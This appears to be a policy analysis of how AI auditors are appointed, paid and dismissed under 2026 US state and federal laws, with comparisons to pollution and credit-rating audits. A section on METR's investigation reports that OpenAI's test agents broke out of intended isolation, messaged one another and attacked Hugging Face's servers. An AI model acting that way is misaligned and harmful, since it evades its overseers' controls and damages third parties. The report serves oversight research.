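- one person from an AI business with more than 100 workers and one from a smaller AI business
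- an academic with experience of AI safety research
- one person for civil society and one for workers
- the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general, or their designees.

The governor would have appointed the first five members. Encode, a campaign group, asked that the legislature choose some of them, so that no single branch of government had undue influence. The bill's author agreed to let the speaker of the Assembly appoint the civil-society member and a Senate committee appoint the workers' member.

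The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no commission. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency designates IVOs and has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. It must consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of groups, including consumer, labour and civil-society organisations and AI companies. It must also convene working groups on standards, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts but need not include consumers or workers.

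Competition between the companies gives some protection. If one company proposes a test that its own model passes easily, its rivals' engineers have good reason to object. But all the companies would probably like audits to be cheap, narrow and confidential, and on those points the safety experts may be the only participants with a reason to disagree.

The loss of the two public seats looks more like ordinary bargaining than capture, and falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the revisions went both for and against industry's interests. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the commission, and the final law is close to a compromise suggested in the committee's analysis, in which agency staff and working groups do more of the work. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0. But the revisions also removed the presumption of reasonable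 care, which developers would probably have valued more than a friendly commission.

### What California now requires of auditors

Under SB 813 as enacted, the agency must consider whether an IVO has the necessary expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but they cannot agree to make the fee depend on the result. The company can still hire a different IVO the year after a harsh report.

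Each year the IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. An IVO that has always earned 80% of its income from one developer would have no change to report, although the agency should have learned this from its application. The IVO does not have to report how many systems it assessed or how many did badly, so legislators could not use these reports to identify an IVO that passes every system.

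The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, including for misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. The law sets no expiry date for a designation, whereas the 2025 bill set three years and the US Copyright Office reviews the MLC every five. A fixed term forces the regulator to review a designation even if nobody has complained. Without one, a lenient IVO could keep its status under SB 813 because the agency was too busy to review it.

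Developers can operate in California without using an IVO or having any other audit. Legislators had already taken audit requirements out of at least four other AI bills, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). A developer that expects a bad report can skip the audit, so voluntary audits will tend to make the industry look better than it is. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

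A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing their own work or any company in which they have an interest that would impair their independence. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

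AB 1405 restricts moves from developer to auditor more than moves from auditor to developer. Someone who worked on a system for its developer cannot audit it for 12 months. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but can take one as soon as it ends. Earlier versions had banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, and a 2025 amendment had tightened the rules on moves between developers and auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. Dropping the 12-month ban on later jobs makes it easier to recruit auditors in a field with few experts, but it also gives auditors a reason not to annoy a company that might hire them next.

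Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to give their reports to anyone except the company they audited. Each report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, but the company already knows what it withheld. A person harmed by a careless audit is in much the same position as a songwriter who may complain about a payment but cannot see the list of plays. The best-informed complaints will probably come from the auditor's own staff, and the law forbids auditors to stop staff from complaining or to retaliate if they do.

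### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

Of these state laws, only Illinois's makes developers hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent audit every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must disclose conflicts of interest in the report. The state's attorney general and emergency-management agency can obtain the report, while the public gets a high-level summary on the developer's website. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

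The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, much of which requires the developer to follow a safety framework it wrote itself. A developer that promises little in its framework will pass more easily. PRS members face a similar limit when they check the society's deductions against rates the society set.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (28 October 2026) credits Virginia as well as California and Illinois. Virginia was the first of the three to legislate, but it has so far ordered only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directed the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether an IVO system was feasible and, if so, whether the state should license the auditors. The bill passed one chamber 84 to 14 and the other 40 to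 0, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model and sponsored SB 813.

Connecticut has gone further than Virginia. Its law dates from 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five IVOs, each under a written agreement that sets minimum auditing standards.

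Each applicant in Connecticut proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, with measures and targets. Companies could favour the IVO with the easiest definition, so a lot depends on how closely the department examines the proposals. However, Connecticut will judge IVOs partly by results. The commissioner can withdraw approval if a verified model causes the harm the IVO was meant to guard against and a serious weakness in the IVO's methods was the cause. California's law lists misconduct and poor work as grounds for removal, but not harm to the people who use the systems.

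The department must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, and a public university institute will choose the criteria. This is better planning than the European Commission did for the 2014 directive, when it measured unpaid royalties only before the reform. But the evaluation will have at most 18 months of evidence, and serious harms may be too rare to show up in that time.

### The federal bills

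In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The IVO would send its audits to the centre, and state attorneys general could also request them. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, probably including the Illinois audit requirement.

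Obernolte introduced the part on advanced AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In late October, the Transparency Coalition still described federal law on the subject as yet to come.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of review. Large frontier developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer could not pass this second review just by keeping modest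 promises, so it addresses the weakness in the Illinois law.

A very large developer would also have less control over what the government learns. At least every six months, the IVO would have to send a report to the developer and to an under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have a week to say so. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model. The public would see a redacted copy of each regular report.

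To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, but its income would then come from the few very large developers. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the IVOs actually are and whether there are enough of them.

The number of IVOs matters because the government can only credibly threaten to revoke a licence if someone else can do the work. Suppose three IVOs each assess two of six very large developers. If one loses its licence, the other two each have to take on 50% more work, and its developers go without an assessor until those IVOs are ready. Greek songwriters had a similar problem after AEPI lost its licence. The bill would require the under secretary to revoke a licence in certain cases, for instance if the IVO missed that models it had approved were inadequately protected. But an official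 who knows there is no replacement may be slow to reach that finding.

### Proposals from researchers, Anthropic and campaigners

Legislators have concentrated on who may audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues deal mainly with how thorough an audit should be. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a short audit of a particular system to continuous checking that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. They also argue that auditors need deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish. A scale like this would help outsiders, because hearing that a model "passed an audit" tells them little unless they know how thorough the audit was.

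Anthropic, which would itself face such audits, published its own proposal in June 2026, and the California committee's analysis quotes it at length. The proposal would require large developers to engage at least one independent evaluator, who could see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the company's conclusions were sound and its redactions appropriate. Evaluators could generally publish anything that wasn't confidential, including complaints about how the company treated them.

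That freedom would do more for the public than a summary written by the developer, since an evaluator could say openly if it was obstructed. The proposal is vaguer about how evaluators would be appointed and dismissed. The developer would choose the evaluator, and Anthropic only suggests exploring a licensing system. It also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail. A company with billions in revenue can afford audits more easily than its smaller rivals, which is a reason to look closely at the revenue thresholds in any such proposal, but not to reject it.

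The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, was more cautious. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepted that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more varied expertise. But it pointed out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most. It also described alternatives to a market of competing IVOs, such as a single independent testing body, government approval before release, or outside assessors who work inside the companies. A single testing body would prevent developers from shopping around for a more lenient auditor, but anyone who captured it would capture the entire system.

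### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor

The table covers the schemes that at least partly set out how the auditor, the developer and the state would deal with each other. It leaves out Virginia's study and the recommendations of Brundage and colleagues and of CDT, which are mainly about what makes an audit effective.

| Scheme | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the full report? | Who can remove the auditor? | What can affected people do? |
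|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 (2025 version, not enacted) | Attorney general designates the MRO | Not specified | Not specified | Attorney general, by not renewing | Sue, but against a presumption of reasonable care |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | State designates or registers; developer chooses | Developer, but not by result | Developer | Government Operations Agency | Report an auditor's misconduct from 2029 |
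| Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Developer | Developer | Developer and two state offices | Developer, by hiring another | Read a summary |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted May 2026, starts July 2027) | State approves up to five; developer chooses | Not specified | Not specified; IVO shares data with the state | Commissioner of consumer protection | Sue the developer, which may cite its verification |
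| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Federal centre licenses; developer chooses | Developer | Federal centre and state attorneys general who opt in | Federal centre | Not sue the IVO for losses |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit (bill, July 2026) | Developer | Developer, but not by result | Developer and under secretary | Developer, by hiring another | Read a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill, July 2026) | Under secretary licenses; developer chooses | Developer | Developer and under secretary; US attorney general on request | Under secretary | Read a redacted report; sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct |
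| Anthropic (proposal, June 2026) | Developer, perhaps from a licensed list | Developer, government or a pooled fund | Evaluator and developer | Not specified | Read the evaluator's own review |

In every scheme where a state or federal body recognises auditors, the developer decides which of them to hire. Each auditor therefore answers to both that body and the developer, but it deals with the developer every week. Affected people can mostly just read, complain or sue after something has gone wrong. None of these schemes lets them choose an auditor, ask one a question or demand a second audit.

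The FRONTIER Act would also give the public only a weak right to complain. Members of the public could report serious safety incidents in confidence, but the under secretary would not have to review their reports. The Act says the under secretary "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. Yet a public report might be the only account of an incident that the developer had not noticed or did not want to disclose.

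### What business groups object to

Business groups argue that AI auditing is not yet a real profession. In a joint letter about AB 1405, quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and two other groups called the field "virtually non-existent". They wanted recognised standards, certified auditors, a duty of confidentiality, and legal consequences for negligent auditors. The Business Software Alliance, another trade body, warned that audits are costly. In Virginia, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed an earlier plan for compulsory verification because it saw no clear evidence that consumers would be safer.

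People with less to gain from delay share some of these doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the audits and risk evaluations in a proposed blueprint for federal rules relied on methods that "do not yet exist". AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

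Immature standards are a good reason not to give a clean audit much weight in court, but a weaker reason to have no audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or whether its managers ignored the results, without an agreed definition of a safe model. If audits wait for mature standards, people are also unlikely to train as AI auditors or develop methods, because nobody will have to hire them.

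The Chamber also complained that SB 813 would give a seven-member commission too much power. It said no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. It also said it was unclear whether the commission would have to follow California's normal rulemaking procedure, with public notice and comment. The concern about procedure was fair, and the committee suggested that the bill's author fix the problem. The Chamber's argument about expertise was less convincing, since a commission can take advice from specialists, as courts and legislatures do.

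The Chamber preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. Companies can pay staff to take part for that long, but few consumer groups can, and Nadesan found that the EU's AI standards bodies had no mechanism to include such groups. Moving decisions from a small commission to a large standards body would therefore bring in more experts, but probably a smaller share of them from outside the industry.

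TechNet added that differing state rules would leave developers with conflicting definitions of good practice, citing Connecticut's pilot and an IVO proposal in Ohio. Repeating the same audit for several states would be wasteful, and SB 813 requires the agency to accept equivalent reports where practicable. Variety has some value while nobody knows which system works, provided that someone compares the results. Connecticut's evaluation must consider other states' laws and recommend ways for states to recognise each other's auditors.

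### When an audit protects the company

The main concern in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) is that a badly designed audit system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", shielding the companies from criticism without helping those they harm. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. Even an accurate audit of this kind may mislead job applicants, because they will assume it covered more than it did.

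The FRONTIER Act also has a narrow scope, though for a better reason. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a faulty AI system overcharged two million customers by $10 each, the total loss would be $20 million, or 2% of the damage threshold. It makes sense for a law on catastrophes to ignore overcharging, but an IVO's approval under such a law should not reassure those customers. Connecticut's pilot covers privacy and property damage as well as injury, so it is closer to the harms most people are likely to face.

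Audits can also protect a company in court. Connecticut lets a developer use its verification as evidence when a private person sues over injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the IVO checked. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored its instructions. It can never use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. Developers still get much of the reward for being audited, but without the worst feature of California's 2025 bill, which would have required courts to start by assuming that the developer was careful.

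The FRONTIER Act would protect the auditor instead. If an approved model caused a catastrophe, people who lost money could not sue the IVO. People who were seriously injured, and the families of those who died, would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the government's rules could not be guilty of it. The Transparency Coalition's case for audits relies on the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. An IVO with this immunity could still lose its licence and its reputation, but it would have much less to fear from a careless mistake.

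There is a practical argument for giving IVOs some protection from liability. Suppose an IVO charges $5 million for an assessment and faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion claim. Its expected loss is $10 million, twice its fee, so no sensible firm would take the job. Capping the IVO's liability at ten times its fee would cut the expected loss to $500,000, which it could insure against and add to its price. Unlike full immunity, a cap would leave a negligent auditor with something to lose, as the business groups in California had asked.

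## Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Under most of the American audit laws and bills of 2026, an AI developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had the same arrangement with their pollution auditors since 1996. In 2009 four economists and the state regulator changed it for a random half of the plants in two regions, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence that auditors' independence affects what they report, although the experiment changed more than who paid them.

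### The Gujarat experiment

Under the old system, an auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could strike off any who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. So many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

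The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
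- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest received 40,000 or 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, and back-checks near the end of the study showed that its audits were unreliable. For particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors at these plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, compared with about 5% at the plants with assigned auditors.

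Some firms worked under both schemes at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore cannot explain this improvement.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This makes sense, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits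 would probably have achieved less without a regulator willing to impose such penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from changing who paid. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the parts probably depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, they could pick lenient ones even if someone else paid. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. A fee of 24,000 rupees would not cover the cost of an honest audit, whoever paid it.

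The accuracy bonus may have had a separate effect. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But all these auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

### What a harsh report costs an auditor

Suppose an AI auditor earns $4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for three more years. If reporting an adverse finding brings a 30% chance of dismissal, it costs the auditor an expected $3.6 million (30% of $12 million). If a public body assigns the auditor instead and the chance of dismissal falls to 2%, the expected loss is $240,000.

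Suppose an auditor would lose $20 million in fines and business if a false report were exposed. If the developer can dismiss the auditor, lying is more profitable than honesty unless the chance of exposure is above 18% ($3.6 million ÷ $20 million). For an assigned auditor, the threshold is only 1.2%. A regulator that thoroughly re-examined one audit in twenty (5%) would therefore deter an assigned auditor from lying, but not one the developer chose. This may be why random assignment and back-checks worked well together in Gujarat.

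### When a rating agency changed who paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but later began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made this change in 1974, after its rival Moody's. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change.

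When investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that gave it a greater conflict of interest, namely those with higher expected fees or weaker borrowers.

This study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, since nobody began assigning raters or repeating their work when the source of payment changed. Its weakness is that it uses Moody's as the benchmark, so although S&P's ratings became more generous, they may have been too harsh before.

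Two other studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared a rating agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had the expertise to give more accurate ratings than it did.

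Reforms of financial auditing have mostly not changed who pays the auditor. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

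### METR took no fee but still depended on OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models for the analysis.

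OpenAI also controlled much of the inquiry. It set the dates that METR could examine, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

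METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report could discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions.

The report was unflattering to OpenAI. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied more and invited the team back twice. None of this suggests that METR hid a major finding, but it shows that an evaluator can have reasons to please a company even if the company doesn't pay it.

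The value of future access can be estimated much like a fee. Suppose donors give an evaluator $8 million a year because it can examine models at four developers, and would give a quarter less if it lost access to one of them. Losing that access would cost the evaluator $2 million a year, or $6 million over three years. If a harsh report creates a 30% chance of this loss, the expected loss is $1.8 million, half as much as for the auditor with the $4 million contract. California's SB 813 forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, but such a rule doesn't reduce an evaluator's dependence on developers for access.

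### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

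OpenAI disputed this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information they had mishandled.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while helping an evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now say less to METR because they do not know what would get them fired. The three researchers said they feared this.

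In November OpenAI began a pilot in which outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the evaluators as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

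Some of the terms are better than those METR had in the summer. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. However, it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a useful protection, but readers would still not learn what the employee had said.

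OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed, though he praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But the possibility of such a sale could influence an evaluator far more than any audit fee, and a rule about fees would not cover it.

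### Measuring independence by more than money

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models. It treats a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. Free credits from a provider give the evaluator only partial control. By this standard, METR would have been more independent if it had run the same tests but bought the same $400,000 of computing with a grant.

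They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control what it ran on achieved partial independence at most. In a 2025 exercise, for example, Kenya's institute created tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran the models itself. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing.

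The result follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. It also rests on published documents, which may leave out some of what evaluators did. But the distinction is useful, because an evaluator can choose good questions and still be unable to check the answers a year later.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three questions:

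- **Who controls the auditor?** A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a separate organisation that it pays gets 2. An audit gets 3 only if someone else appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access.
- **Does the auditor use the same technology as the system it is auditing?** An AI auditor built on the same model is likely to have the same blind spots.
- **Could someone have altered the evidence?** An agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that its developer controls get 1. Higher grades require technical safeguards that would reveal tampering by the developer too.

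The overall grade is the lowest of the three. METR's inquiry would probably get no more than 1, because it relied on transcripts from OpenAI. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the inquiry also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If a government had appointed and paid METR and given it a right of access, the grade for control would have risen to 3, but the overall grade would not have changed.

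Shared technology matters because a second check is useful only if it catches faults the first one missed. Suppose a developer's system misses 20 faults out of 100, and an AI auditor also misses 20 of the 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 faults get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 12 do, and if they always miss the same faults, all 20 do.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If *n* auditors make mistakes with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about this many independent ones:

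*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, ten of them are worth about 1.8 independent auditors, and even a thousand are worth less than two. Human reviewers can help because they do not share the model's components. But METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle find. That figure depends on values they chose rather than measured, including an assumption that 90% of the misses by an AI auditor from the same model family have a shared cause. The figure therefore illustrates the problem but does not show how large the problem is in practice.

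Using the lowest grade as the overall grade is also rather harsh, because an audit graded 3, 3 and 1 gets the same result as one graded 1, 1 and 1, although it is clearly more independent. Publishing all three grades, as the proposal requires, avoids much of this problem. Even then, the grades measure only independence, so an auditor that scores 3 on everything may still have asked the wrong questions.

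### Why developers want to choose

Developers have reasonable grounds for wanting to choose their own evaluators, most obviously expertise. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it works with outside organisations that have "deep expertise" in particular risks. For GPT-5, those risks included deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work. Few organisations can test all of these well, and an official who assigned evaluators at random might send a hacking specialist to assess a biological risk.

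Confidentiality is another reason. METR saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which could have revealed much about how OpenAI trains its models. A developer will share such material more readily with people it trusts than with strangers who may soon work for a competitor.

A developer can also quickly bring in an evaluator it already knows. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible for the hack. METR's team was on site by the evening of 29 July, while OpenAI was still investigating. A public body that first had to advertise a contract might have taken months.

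These are good arguments for keeping a list of qualified evaluators who have already signed confidentiality agreements, but weaker ones for letting the developer pick from it. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned only auditors whom the regulator had already certified. A public body could keep a list of specialists in each kind of risk and assign one within days.

The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, whereas OpenAI's pilot used four organisations. If only three evaluators can do a particular job and two of them already work closely with the developer, a random choice will usually pick one of those two.

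Speed also helps only once the developer knows it has a problem and decides to tell someone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that at least a week passed between the agents' first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Comparing the remedies

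The table shows several possible remedies applied to the auditor with the $4 million contract, assuming that a developer able to dismiss its auditor does so after 30% of adverse findings.

| Remedy | Expected loss from reporting an adverse finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6 million | Developer can replace a strict auditor |
| Pooled fund or levy, but developer chooses | $3.6 million | Lenient auditors still win more work |
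| Public body or independent fund assigns | $0.24 million | Developer may still control access |
| Three-year limit on each contract | $2.4 million after the first audit, $1.2 million after the second, nothing after the third | Auditor may want work from other developers |
| Cooling-off period | $3.6 million | Affects only job offers to the auditor's staff |
| Disclosure | $3.6 million | Readers have to judge the effect themselves |

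A pooled fund therefore works only if it also chooses the auditor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would both pay and choose the auditors. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. The plan also calls for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

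The main problem with the plan is that contributions would be voluntary. Suppose five companies each pay $30 million a year. A company that leaves takes a fifth of the fund's income with it, so the fund's managers have a reason to keep each of them happy. A large publisher has much the same leverage over a collecting society when it threatens to leave.

A compulsory levy would remove that threat. American streaming services already have to pay the MLC's running costs, and AI developers could pay for audits in a similar way. In the Gujarat experiment, the central pool contained money raised for the study rather than contributions from the plants, so the experiment did not test a levy. Developers who disliked the audits might lobby to reduce the levy, but they would have to persuade legislators, which is harder than not renewing a contract.

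Assignment by a public body makes the largest difference in the example, if the auditor also has a legal right to enter the company and see its records. Without that right, the developer could give an assigned auditor much less access than OpenAI gave METR. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require such investigations after serious incidents if companies will not agree to them. Assignment under such a law would also relieve evaluators of METR's worry that a harsh report will lead to fewer invitations. But it would give the public body a great deal of power, and a captured body could assign lenient auditors to every company.

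Regular rotation is less disruptive, and Koivula and Tlaie recommend it as an addition to their fund. In the table, rotation reduces the auditor's loss as the contract nears its end. But Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. An auditor that has to leave one client needs another, and a reputation for leniency helps it find one. Each new auditor also has to spend time learning how the developer's systems work.

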